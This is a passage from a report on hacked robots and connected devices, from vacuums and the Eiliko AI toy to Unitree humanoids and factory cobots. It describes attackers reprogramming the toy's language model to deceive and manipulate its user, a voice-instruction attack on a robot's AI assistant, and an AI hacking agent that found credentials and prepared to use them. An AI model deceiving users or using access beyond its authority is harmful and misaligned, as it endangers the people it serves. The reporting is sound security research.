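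Ecovacs blamed "credential stuffing", in which attackers try passwords leaked from other websites on a new service. This would explain why the known victims were few and scattered, since it works only on people who reuse passwords. It does not easily explain why the abuse continued after Swenson changed his password. The service may not have logged out people who were already connected when he changed it. In that case the attackers may have got in with a reused password, but Ecovacs would share the blame for letting them stay.

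Security researchers had also warned Ecovacs before the attacks. They had found significant flaws in the company's robots and their control app, according to Android Authority's *Hackers turn robot vacs across the US into obscenity-yelling machines* (2024). There is no public evidence that the attackers used these flaws. If Ecovacs was right about the cause, its case also differs from the server fault at DJI and Shark, because each stolen password would have opened only one customer's account.

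Gizmodo's *Hacked Robot Vacuums Across the U.S. Started Yelling Slurs* reports that one owner concluded the hack "could have been worse". These attackers revealed themselves by shouting. Someone who only wanted to watch could have stayed quiet, and the family might never have looked at the app. The known attacks may therefore be the ones that were easiest to notice.

### DJI Romo: an owner who found 7,000 vacuums

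Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and he extracted the token that proved he owned it. When his own app connected to the servers, they gave him access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Fortune. Tom's Hardware puts the number at roughly 6,700.

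Azdoufal could view live video, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He demonstrated his access to a reporter from The Verge, whose account, *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (2026), describes thousands of vacuums each sending data every three seconds, including its serial number and the rooms it was cleaning. A floor plan and a live camera could show a burglar how to get around a home and whether anyone was there.

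SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* presents Azdoufal's discovery of the flaw as an accident, which is relevant to the likelihood of an attack. His own valid token gave him access, so he did not have to defeat the server's defences. The coding assistant did part of the analysis that would once have required a specialist. Azdoufal is a software engineer, so his experience does not show that anyone could have done the same, but it suggests that the expertise needed for such an attack is falling.

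DJI gave a different account of who found the flaw, saying it had discovered the problem internally in late January 2026 and sent out automatic updates on 8 and 10 February. Gadget Review's *How a Software Engineer Gained Control of 7,000 Robot Vacuums* also reports that Azdoufal and The Verge found the first fixes incomplete. They said that people could still watch a vacuum's video without entering its PIN, and that there was a second severe flaw, which they did not describe publicly because DJI had not yet fixed it.

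Both accounts of the discovery could be true, because a company and a customer can find the same flaw independently. Outsiders cannot check DJI's claim that it found the flaw itself, but if that is true, DJI knew for at least a week before its first update that strangers could look into its customers' homes. Its claim that it had "resolved" the issue is harder to defend, because the video problem remained.

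DJI later paid Azdoufal a $30,000 reward, according to Tom's Hardware. Companies usually pay such rewards for flaws they did not already know about, so the payment suggests that he reported a flaw that was new to DJI, which might have been the original fault or one of the others.

### Shark: two vacuums and 674,000 replies

The Shark flaw had the same cause as DJI's but involved a much larger fleet. A researcher known as tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum and extracted its certificate. SharkNinja runs its service on Amazon's cloud, AWS, which divides its data centres into regions. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that the certificate let its holder send and receive messages for any Shark vacuum in the same region. To reach vacuums in other regions, an attacker would presumably have needed a certificate from each.

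Tom's Hardware reports that the holder of one certificate could run commands on other vacuums as root, the same level of control that Makris had over the Yarbo mowers. That gave access to the camera, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password, which the vacuum kept in plain text. Because the vacuum is already on the home network, an attacker who controls it may also be able to reach computers and other appliances.

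Tokay0 demonstrated control of two purchased vacuums. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers during 24 hours of observation in one AWS region, and that about 674,000 devices responded to a probe of the feature that carries commands.

A reply shows that a vacuum was online, that a message from a stranger's certificate reached it, and that its command feature answered. It does not show that the vacuum would have carried out a harmful command, so the replies do not mean that tokay0 hacked 674,000 vacuums. To test whether a vacuum would obey, tokay0 would have had to run commands on strangers' machines, which would have been an attack on them. Models may also differ in their software, and some of the vacuums that answer may not have cameras.

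The figure could also be too low, because it leaves out other regions and any vacuum that was offline that day. The tests on two vacuums show what an attacker could do to a machine, and the replies give a rough idea of how many machines might have been vulnerable to the same attack. That number was probably in the hundreds of thousands, but the evidence doesn't support an exact count.

Edwin Shuttleworth, who tests systems for weaknesses at the security company Finite State, called the flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". SharkNinja could fix it simply by changing a policy in its AWS account to limit each certificate to messages for its own vacuum. A server alarm for unusual behaviour could also have detected the researcher, or an attacker, within minutes, because no ordinary vacuum needs to receive messages for more than a million others.

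SharkNinja took much longer than that to act. CyberInsider reports that the company acknowledged tokay0's report in March 2026. Researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. That period passed without a fix, and tokay0 published the technical analysis on 13 July. SharkNinja repaired the flaw on 20 July. Four days later it told the review site Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability", according to *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026).

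SharkNinja fixed the flaw about four months after acknowledging the report, but only a week after publication. A policy change across such a large fleet needs testing, because a mistake could cut off customers' own access. Even so, the quick fix after publication suggests that the flaw had not been a high priority before.

### Eiliko: a toy that stored conversations

Eiliko is a palm-sized robot with an animated face that holds spoken conversations. Its maker, Energize Lab, also sells a similar robot called Eilik. After his work on the DJI vacuum, Azdoufal bought an Eiliko in Japan in the summer of 2026 and examined its app.

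The toy does very little processing itself. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* explains that the toy sends the user's speech to servers in Beijing, where software turns it into text. Qwen, a language model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, writes a reply, which the server converts into a synthetic voice and sends to the toy. Whoever controls the server can therefore read what a child has said and decide what the toy says back.

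Azdoufal found that some of these systems did not check identity at all. This is a more basic failure than those at DJI and Shark, where an attacker needed a genuine credential. The app also contacted Energize Lab's servers over unencrypted connections, so someone on the same network might have been able to read or change the traffic.

TechSpot, drawing on The Verge's investigation, reports that Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots. Cybernews, drawing on Azdoufal's own report, gives about 8.3 million. The published accounts do not explain the difference, but either total averages more than 100 conversations per robot.

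The size of the fleet also depends on what one counts:

| Measure, from company data that Azdoufal obtained | Robots |
|---|---|
| Robots made | About 171,000 |
| Robots registered to a user account | About 74,500 |
| Robots that connected to the cloud in the past year | 61,500 to 68,000 |

Azdoufal also counted 103,956 household internet addresses for the Eiliko line, more than the number of active robots. One household's address can change several times a year, which could explain the difference.

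Energize Lab's service stored conversations and analysed them every night to update profiles with up to 24 categories of information, such as names, ages, family relationships and personality. One profile described a 52-year-old customer service worker as kind and empathetic, but also as isolated and slow to trust her family. These details would help a fraudster approach her. Azdoufal could search the conversations by keyword, and when he entered "suicide" he found passages in which users had asked about death.

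More than 31,000 of the profiles belonged to children. Clubic's *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* gives that figure for the United States alone, while Cybernews reports almost 32,000 without naming a country, so the worldwide total is uncertain. The service also kept photographs of children and short sound recordings at web addresses that anyone could open. The photographs appear to come from a larger robot with a camera, made by the same company. One of the recordings is of a baby crying. According to Clubic, the company's privacy policy promised to delete such recordings after processing them.

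The Verge checked that new customers were also exposed. Its reporter, Sean Hollister, bought an Eiliko in August and spoke to it for ten minutes the next day. When he asked whether it shared what it heard, it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript of the conversation within minutes.

### Rewriting what the toy said

Azdoufal then remotely changed the memory of Hollister's robot and altered how its language model responded. The toy called the reporter Martha, told him his parents had died in a car accident, and advised him to avoid people with green hair. It also insisted the Earth was flat, and when Hollister mentioned a teacher who had taught him otherwise, it told him to believe the toy instead.

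Some safeguards still worked. When Hollister asked whether he should get into a stranger's car, the toy warned him not to, which would protect a child. When he asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said it was still learning about the topic. That reply avoids a falsehood but doesn't give a child the correct answer.

These replies probably came from the language model's training or from instructions that Azdoufal had not replaced. Neither gives much protection against someone who controls the server. Cybernews reports that the exposed settings also let Azdoufal connect a robot to a different AI model, give it a new voice and rewrite the instructions that shape its personality. An attacker who substitutes another model removes any caution built into the original. In a later test, Hollister reconnected the toy to the internet at Azdoufal's request, and it gave him sexually explicit, coercive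 commands.

Azdoufal said that an attacker could make similar changes to every active robot at once. He tested only individual robots, so he did not prove that the servers would have handled a change to the whole fleet. His tests showed that an attacker would not have needed physical access to the toys. Owners would have had no warning, since the replacement voices sounded natural and nothing indicated that a different model was answering.

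The flaw that let anyone change the AI model scores 9.8 on CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10 for the technical severity of software flaws. A score this high usually means that an attacker can use the flaw over the internet without a login or any action by the victim. The score does not reflect the age of the person listening, who may be a six-year-old child.

Azdoufal also found signs that hackers had broken into a server that Energize Lab shared with two organisations in Pakistan, one of them a college in Rawalpindi. They had installed malicious software through the college's website in March 2026. Azdoufal judged that they were "one permission check away" from replacing the robots' software. He found no evidence that they had done so, and no robot or child is known to have been affected. The hackers may not have known that the server had anything to do with toys.

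### Why speech counts as an unauthorised action

An unauthorised action need not involve movement, so a vacuum or toy made to say rude or false things belongs in the same category as a robot that hits someone. The toy Eiliko mostly talks. It weighs about 230 grams and can't hurt anyone by moving, so an attacker who wanted to harm its owner would use its voice.

Speech can also lead to physical harm, even if the robot cannot move objects, because the listener may act on it. An attacker could use a toy to tell a child to open the front door or undress in front of a camera, and the child may obey because the toy is a familiar companion. Hollister's tests cannot show how often this would work, because he was an adult who knew that Azdoufal was controlling the toy.

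Language models also produce false and offensive statements without any attacker, and a parent who overhears one cannot tell whether an attacker caused it. The altered Eiliko is a security problem because an outsider chose its words. Ordinary errors are unlikely to serve an attacker's purpose or to occur in thousands of homes at once, but an attacker can arrange both and use the stored profiles to decide what to say to each person. For example, the toy might offer the isolated customer service worker sympathy and then ask for money.

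Some incident databases count speech as harm. OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies the insults from an Ecovacs vacuum as actual harm. The entry carries little authority, since an AI system wrote it and it does not represent the OECD's official view. The classification is sound, though, because someone who hears racial abuse from a machine at home has been harmed even if the machine causes no physical damage.

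The Gemini risk assessment also counts offensive messages as a threat, but its scale rates even a significant effect on mental health as only a moderate impact. That rating seems too low for a toy that tells a young child that their parents are dead.

### How the four companies responded

Energize Lab was the hardest of the four companies to reach. Origo's *13 millió beszélgetéshez férhettek hozzá* (2026) reports that Azdoufal tried to alert it and that The Verge spent more than a month trying to get an answer. The Verge wrote to ten company email addresses and contacted employees on LinkedIn but got no substantive reply. After the story appeared, the company admitted basic security problems and apologised. TGRT Haber's *Sevimli yüzün arkasında büyük tehlike* reports that it closed outside access, disabled the interface that let outsiders change the robots' answers, and suspended the long-term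 memory feature.

The speed of the four responses varied widely:

| Maker | When the maker learned of a problem | When it fixed the problem | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs | Before the attacks of May 2024, from researchers | No confirmed date | Unknown |
| DJI | Late January 2026, by its own account | 8 and 10 February 2026, with some flaws left open | About two weeks for the main flaw |
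| SharkNinja | March 2026 at the latest | 20 July 2026 | About four months |
| Energize Lab | Unclear, as messages went unanswered | After publication in October 2026 | Probably more than a month |

These times are not strictly comparable. DJI's depends on when the company says it found the flaw, and SharkNinja's on when it acknowledged a report. Technical difficulty does not seem to explain the gap, because both companies had to fix the same kind of permissions mistake.

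Publicity appears to have mattered more. SharkNinja and Energize Lab acted after researchers or reporters had published the flaws, and DJI still had flaws to fix when The Verge reported on the Romo. But the public record may exaggerate the effect of publicity, because companies that quietly fix a flaw within a week rarely make the news.

tokay0 published the flaw before SharkNinja had repaired it, so for a week in July anyone who could read the analysis and extract a certificate might have been able to enter Shark owners' homes through their vacuums. But the owners had already been exposed for months, and while the flaw was secret they had no reason to disconnect the vacuums. Since SharkNinja had let the 90 days pass, publication was probably better for its customers.

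The companies' explanations are not equally credible. Ecovacs blamed its customers' passwords, although researchers had already warned it about its products. DJI announced too early that it had solved the problem. SharkNinja's statement is more credible because tokay0's finding concerned a single permission, which the company could correct in one place. Energize Lab's measures address the flaws that Azdoufal described, but the company has suspended the memory feature only temporarily and will have to show that it is secure before restoring it.

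Fixing a flaw also doesn't show whether anyone exploited it earlier. To find out, the maker has to search its server records for credentials that were used to access other people's machines. If it never kept such records, it cannot honestly tell customers that nobody watched them.

### What owners can do

Owners can do little about a fault in the maker's server. Changing a password may keep out someone who has stolen the old one, but it would not have stopped Azdoufal or tokay0. Azdoufal advised Eiliko owners not to tell the toy anything sensitive and to consider switching off its cloud conversations, which are the main reason to buy it. The Ecovacs owners stopped the abuse by cutting the power.

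Some buyers now prefer vacuums that work entirely offline, according to Tom's Hardware. A vacuum can navigate a room without sending its map or video to the maker, so keeping it offline removes most of the risk described here, though the owner can no longer control it remotely from a phone. A talking toy is harder to take offline, because a capable language model needs more computing power than a cheap 230-gram robot can hold. With such toys, children's safety depends largely on how well the maker protects its servers, which parents have no practical way to check before buying.

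## Walking robots taken over from nearby: Unitree and Ghost Robotics

The attacks on vacuums and the Eiliko toy went through the makers' servers, so the attacker could be anywhere. Researchers have also taken over walking robots by radio from the same room. Most of the published work is about Unitree, a Chinese company that makes four-legged robots such as the Go2 and humanoids such as the G1.

It is unclear how many of these robots are in use. The security firm Darknavy said more than 50,000 G1s had been sold by December 2025, according to heise's *39C3*. But Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that Unitree shipped just over 5,500 humanoids of all models in 2025, which made it the world's largest supplier. Darknavy's number may include four-legged robots.

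Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded Alias Robotics, says researchers concentrate on Unitree's robots because they are affordable and easy to buy. The company's long list of flaws therefore does not prove that its robots are the least secure. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) reports that Darknavy also took control of a four-legged robot made by a competitor, Deep Robotics, in an hour.

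### Why setup over Bluetooth is a weak point

A new robot needs its owner's Wi-Fi password but usually has no keyboard, so the owner's phone sends the password over Bluetooth. The robot has to accept this message from a phone it has never connected to, and it may not yet have an internet connection to check who its owner is. If it cannot distinguish the owner's phone from a stranger's, anyone in Bluetooth range can run the setup.

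Andreas Makris, who also took control of the Yarbo mowers, and Kevin Finisterre found this problem in the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids. They published it as UniPwn on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that every robot encrypted its setup messages with the same key, so anybody who had it could pass as the owner's phone. The robots also ran part of the Wi-Fi details they received as a command, with root privileges. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot, but the same flaw would have allowed any other command.

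Either mistake would have done less damage without the other. With a separate key for each robot, a stranger could not have sent one a command so easily. If the robot had treated the Wi-Fi details purely as text, a stranger could still have moved it to a different network but would not have gained root control this way.

By 2026 the G1 EDU, a version for researchers and developers, had a better design. Each robot had its own key and sent out an encrypted copy over Bluetooth, which only Unitree's cloud service could decrypt. But Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, found that the service would decrypt it for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot. This is the same authorisation failure as in the DJI and Shark vacuums. Laflamme used the key and a memory error in the robot's setup software to gain root control.

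Laflamme published this demonstration, known as UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) says it worked on any G1 within Bluetooth range. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) more cautiously notes that Unitree sells the G1 and G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody has confirmed the flaws in its other robots.

### What control of the robot's computer allows

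An attacker with root control of a G1 can use everything connected to its computer, including the motors, cameras, microphones and speaker. Laflamme adds that an attacker could replace the AI models that interpret what the robot sees, or switch off its collision detection. He also mentions that an attacker could steal the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds and costs about $20,000, by walking it off the premises.

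The possible injuries depend on the robot's weight and speed. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, calculates that a 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres per second carries 225 joules of energy, about the same as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres. Energy rises with the square of speed, so halving the speed reduces it to about 56 joules. A software speed limit would make serious injuries less likely, but an attacker with root control may be able to remove it.

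A walking robot can also hurt someone by falling. It has to correct its balance between 100 and 1,000 times a second, whereas a wheeled robot can stop. Sabouri estimates that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds could make a four-legged robot miss a step on the stairs. That seems pessimistic for a robot that balances using its onboard computer and takes only general directions from the operator. But UniBLEed gave Laflamme control of the computer responsible for the G1's walking, and an attacker with that control could make the robot fall without disturbing the operator's connection.

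The best evidence that an attacker can make the robot attack a person comes from Darknavy. Qiao describes a demonstration for a reporter from the news service Yicai, in which the researcher Qu Shipei hijacked a Unitree humanoid. After about a minute, a light on the robot's head changed from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

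Darknavy had also shown an attack on stage at the GEEKCon hacking competition in Shanghai in late 2025. Accounts of it are second-hand. *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), a research note from the investment firm Activant Capital, describes a G1 that struck a mannequin over the head after a spoken command. In December 2025, at a hacker conference in Hamburg, the researchers showed a recording of a G1 punching a test dummy when it heard a codeword. They had rewritten its control software to add the punches, which took two weeks of work on the code protecting that software. An attacker who only wanted to steer a robot into someone would not need to rewrite the software.

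The Hamburg talk also covered the G1's handheld radio remote control. Its signals were unencrypted and had only a weak identity check, so the researchers could steer another person's G1 without touching it or knowing its pairing password. *Skynet Starter Kit*, the conference summary (Qu), also describes a longer-range attack. By combining a spoken or written instruction to the robot's AI assistant with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, Darknavy could gain root control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet.

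A compromised robot can be used to attack other computers. Researchers at Alias Robotics and their collaborators installed an AI hacking agent on a G1, and it found credentials that the robot used to connect to Unitree's servers. The agent prepared to log in with them, but the researchers stopped before it did so. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, argue that a humanoid could also carry an attack into a facility that has no internet connection. They did not test this, but a robot that can walk past a locked door might get close to equipment that an attacker outside cannot reach by radio.

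### Data the G1 sent without telling its owner

The same team found that the G1 was sending data to outside servers even when nobody had attacked it. According to *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), the robot connects to the servers within five seconds of starting up. Every 300 seconds it sends data on its condition, including battery readings, the position and temperature of each joint, its orientation and a list of running software. Mayoral-Vilches traced the servers to China and found no request for the owner's consent, no notice and no way to opt out.

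The evidence does not support the claim in his report's summary that the robot also transmits sound and images. The sample message he published contains only data about the machine, and his shorter paper with Makris and Finisterre says they could not confirm from their limited inspection that it sent audio or video.

The amount of data also makes continuous recording unlikely, at least over the connections they measured. In ten minutes the robot sent 187,378 bytes to one server and 27,301 to another:

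(187,378 + 27,301) bytes × 8 bits ÷ 600 seconds ≈ 2,900 bits per second

Ordinary compressed speech needs at least twice that, and high-definition video needs hundreds of times as much. Mayoral-Vilches also reports that the robot sent data to the first server at about 1.03 million bits per second, but at that rate it would have sent about 77 million bytes in ten minutes. His figure may be the connection's momentary speed rather than an average.

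This does not rule out other recording. The condition reports are about 4,600 bytes each, so two or three account for less than a tenth of the data sent to the main server. The published description doesn't explain the rest. The G1 also had a separate connection for its voice assistant, and software that could stream video to the cloud. Sound and video travelled inside the robot without encryption, so somebody on the same local network could have intercepted them.

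Alias Robotics sells robot security and developed the hacking agent, and both papers conclude that robots need security AI of this kind. The researchers still rated the G1's security B+ and called it the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Part of that praise is hard to accept, because they credit the G1 with having no hardcoded secrets when they compare it with the rest of the industry, yet one of their main findings is a secret key built into every robot.

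Unitree designed the condition reports and runs the servers, so the reports were not a compromise in the usual sense, but the difference is small to the owner. A hospital or research laboratory may not want outsiders to know when its robot is active, and it cannot object to a transmission it does not know about. Governments also worry about foreign data collection, and the United States now restricts new foreign-made robots.

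### How far an attack could spread between robots

A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. A flaw is "wormable" if it makes such a program possible, whether or not anyone has written one. Makris and Finisterre described UniPwn as wormable because the attack requires no action by the owner, gives full control of the robot, and works over Bluetooth. A compromised robot could therefore use its own Bluetooth to search for other Unitree robots in range and attack them.

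The public record of the flaw, GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), seems to contradict them, since it marks the attack as not automatable. This may be because an attacker has to get within Bluetooth range of the first robot, though a worm would need a person to do that only once.

Researchers have tested the spread from one robot to another on very few robots. At GEEKCon, Qu and his colleague Xu Zikai took over one robot by voice and used it to take over a second, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025). Laflamme tested UniBLEed on two G1s in one room.

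A test with two robots can show that one can compromise another, but not that the infection would keep spreading, how often attempts fail, or how well the attack works through walls. A worm dies out if each compromised robot infects fewer than one other on average. This is likely in ordinary homes, where the nearest Unitree robot may be streets away. In a warehouse, a university laboratory or a trade fair, dozens could be within range of one another. A robot that moves between such places could carry the worm from one to the next.

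Unitree could stop UniBLEed from spreading by changing its cloud service, which would not have worked for UniPwn. In Laflamme's demonstration, the attacker had to request each new robot's key from Unitree's cloud. Unitree added an ownership check in July 2026, and Laflamme confirms that it blocks the exact method he used. The check doesn't protect a robot whose key an attacker had already obtained. A worm based on UniPwn would already have had the shared key, so Unitree would have had to update the robots themselves.

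### When the operator cannot get the robot back

Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics, has flaws that could let an attacker shut out the person operating it. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that the robot's control messages are not encrypted and that the robot does not check who sent them. An attacker could record the messages from the operator's tablet, imitate the tablet and take full control. The most serious of the three flaws scores 9.2 on CVSS. The robot can also receive commands over the mobile phone network, so the attacker might not need to be nearby.

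Nine months later, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026) listed three more. Their effects on the operator are quite different:

| Weakness | What an intruder could do | Effect on the rightful operator | CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No login for the control interface | Watch the cameras, steer the robot, trigger its emergency stop | The robot may move or stop unexpectedly | 8.7 |
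| Several users can connect at once | Watch live video and partly control the robot | Stays connected and may notice nothing | 7.7 |
| No protection against altered messages | Disconnect the operator's controller and send other commands | Cannot regain control | 8.7 |

An intruder who watches through the cameras misuses the robot, but the operator can still drive it. If the intruder disconnects the controller, the operator loses control, even if the intruder never gives the robot another command. If this happens while the robot is inspecting a leak in a chemical plant, the people waiting for its readings no longer get them, and the operator cannot move it if it is blocking an escape route. Someone may have to fetch it on foot, exposing them to the danger the robot was supposed to keep people away from.

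CVSS scores barely reflect this difference. All three flaws have the highest impact ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the shared-connection flaw scores lower because the attack is more difficult. A plant manager would probably care more about whether the operator can still stop the robot.

An intruder can use the Vision 60's emergency stop command to immobilise it, and an operator's own stop command may not arrive if it is sent over the hijacked connection. A stop button with its own radio link would be safer if that link was secure. A button on the robot's body needs no radio, but somebody has to approach the robot to press it. Cutting the power can also make a walking robot collapse, so it is a poor option on stairs or above a person.

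An attacker can also lock an owner out through an account. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, examined Unitree's Go2 and found ten weaknesses, which they call the "Ten Sins". Two of these could let an attacker within Bluetooth range obtain the details needed to register a new or reset robot before its owner does, and remove an existing owner from the account. The attacker could then register the robot, and repeat the process if the owner regained it.

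The other eight weaknesses would give an attacker different ways in. A nearby attacker could learn the Wi-Fi password and use it to enter the home network, where the robot accepted a default password that it never required owners to change. A malicious app on the owner's phone could send the robot movement commands through Unitree's app. Someone with a USB cable could copy or replace all the robot's software. Huang and colleagues describe all ten weaknesses as previously undocumented, but the shared Bluetooth key and its predictable greeting were already part of UniPwn.

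Makris has suggested another form of lock-out, in which malicious software stops a robot from installing updates. The owner could still drive the robot and would have no obvious reason to suspect anything, but Unitree could no longer repair it remotely.

INCIBE reported no solution for the Vision 60 in either advisory. Ghost Robotics may have fixed some of the flaws since then without announcing it. But the 2026 advisory again describes messages that the robot cannot authenticate, so the company had probably not fixed the underlying weakness in the nine months between the advisories.

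### How Unitree's responses changed

Unitree became much more cooperative after UniPwn, although its fixes remained incomplete:

| Published | Finding | Unitree's response |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | UniPwn | Stopped answering the researchers before publication, then announced that most fixes were complete |
| December 2025 | Radio takeover of the G1 | Said that only the next generation of hardware could fix it |
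| February 2026 | Two flaws in the Go2 | Replied within a day; issued firmware for one, but will probably leave the other in the EDU version |
| August 2026 | UniBLEed | Added a cloud check in July and paid $5,000; no confirmed firmware fix at publication |

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree about UniPwn in May 2025. According to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*, the company told them that a fix would require new versions of the whole system and take quarters or years. On 29 September, nine days after they published their findings, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would deliver them soon. Either its earlier estimate was far too long or the fixes it had yet to complete were the difficult ones.

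Unitree set up a security department in the second half of 2025 and opened an official channel for reporting flaws on 19 November. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes in detail how these arrangements worked. Laflamme and another researcher received a Go2 on 24 October and two days later found a serious flaw that let anyone on the robot's local network run programs on it as root. They then found they could do the same by altering actions stored in the owner's phone app. The robot would run the altered actions whenever someone pressed a button on its controller.

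Unitree's security team reproduced both attacks in November. Embarrassingly, a confidential report that the researchers had shared only with the company appeared on X, posted by a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory. Laflamme believes that person made an honest mistake. He still praises Unitree's team as prompt and professional, but says it needs more staff.

Firmware V1.1.13, which Unitree released on 24 February 2026, addressed the attack that used the phone app. Laflamme expects the local-network flaw to remain in the EDU version because researchers buy that version to run their own programs on it and need the open interface. An open interface makes sense on an isolated laboratory bench, but on a university's shared Wi-Fi it exposes the robot to anyone who can join the network.

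NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that someone could alter a Unitree firmware update and the robot would still accept it as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect every product the company was selling in late February. It was less urgent than UniPwn because nobody had publicly documented a way to install such an update without the owner noticing. It is still serious because Unitree relies on updates to fix other security flaws.

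Unitree's response to UniBLEed was its best so far. It fixed the flaw in its cloud service about two months after Laflamme reported it, and he called the collaboration close to ideal. But the Bluetooth and memory errors are in the robot's own software. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists every firmware version up to 1.5.2 as affected, and The Hacker News found no guidance from Unitree naming a fixed version. Paganini advises organisations to check whether their robot has the patch, which is difficult if they do not know which version contains it.

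Mayoral-Vilches recommends connecting the robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network and disabling Bluetooth. Disabling Bluetooth would block UniPwn and the Bluetooth route in UniBLEed, and the isolated network would keep an intruder from reaching other computers. Neither measure would stop someone from imitating the G1's radio remote control, and owners have to wait for new hardware to fix that.

### Attacks on real users

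No public source documents a malicious takeover of a real user's Unitree or Ghost Robotics robot. UniPwn's public record lists only a proof of concept, and INCIBE marks the Vision 60 flaws as not exploited. Mayoral-Vilches quotes other researchers who had found no major, publicly documented cyberattack on any humanoid by 2025.

The closest thing to an exception involves the Go1, an older four-legged robot that kept a connection open to a remote-access service without its operator's knowledge. Makris reported this as a backdoor. In a statement in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree called it a vulnerability and said that hackers had illegally obtained the service's management key. Unitree was responding to claims by bloggers, so the "hackers" may have been the people who investigated the flaw. The published part of the statement does not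 identify any customer whose robot the hackers misused.

Xu told Yicai that an out-of-control robot had injured the foot of someone at his company, and that a four-legged robot had slammed into children at a conference in Beijing in August 2025. Neither he nor Yicai attributed these incidents to hacking. The incidents show that the robots can injure people outside a staged demonstration, but they do not make an attack more likely.

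As with the Ecovacs vacuums, spying could go unnoticed, so the lack of documented attacks is more reassuring about violence than about spying. Huang and colleagues warn that once an attacker has replaced a Go2's software, its owner cannot verify what is running on it. Makris had this worry about Nottinghamshire Police in England, which had begun testing a Go2. He and Finisterre tried to warn the force before publishing UniPwn, but it did not reply.

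## Factory robots: injury, stoppage and defective products

A factory robot may work beside people all day, and an intruder can use it to damage the products it makes. It usually stands in one place, so an intruder cannot send it after someone, as Darknavy did with a Unitree humanoid. On 11 May 2026, the Danish robot-arm manufacturer Universal Robots disclosed a critical flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs many of its arms. The company's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.8 and lists every version before 5.25.1 as affected.

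Conventional robot arms move fast and hit hard, so factories usually put a cage around them. The company's collaborative robots, or cobots, work without a cage and therefore have to limit their own speed and force. An international specification, ISO/TS 15066, sets the maximum force and pressure a cobot may apply to each part of the body.

The flaw is in the Dashboard Server, a feature that lets other computers control the robot over a network. As with UniPwn, the robot's operating system could run some of the text it received as a command. An intruder needed no password, but the Dashboard Server had to be switched on and reachable over the network. Universal Robots notes that a company's firewall normally blocks direct access from the internet.

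Firewalls do not always keep industrial robots off the internet. In 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues reported in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* that search services for internet-connected devices listed 28 pieces of industrial robot equipment. One robot controller needed no login.

An intruder could also start from another computer inside the factory. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the Universal Robots flaw, says this may not be difficult because factory networks are often "flat", meaning any machine can reach any other. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, she describes complete control of one cobot as the least severe outcome, and control of all of a factory's cobots and the equipment connected to them as the worst. CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) marks the attack as one a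 program could carry out automatically, so taking over twenty arms might need little more work than taking over one.

Neither advisory explains whether an intruder could change the cobot's safety functions, the parts of its control system meant to prevent injury, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit. Mens describes the vulnerable computer as running the robot's "application layer", so the safety functions may run separately. Even if they do, an intruder could make the arm do the wrong task within its normal limits. That might be harmless with a soft gripper, but a cobot holding a blade can cut someone without pushing hard.

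CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw when it published its advisory on 14 May.

### Why the repair depends on each factory

SharkNinja repaired its vacuums by changing a policy on its own servers. Universal Robots could release a corrected version of PolyScope, but each customer has to take the arm out of production, install the update and check that the arm still works properly.

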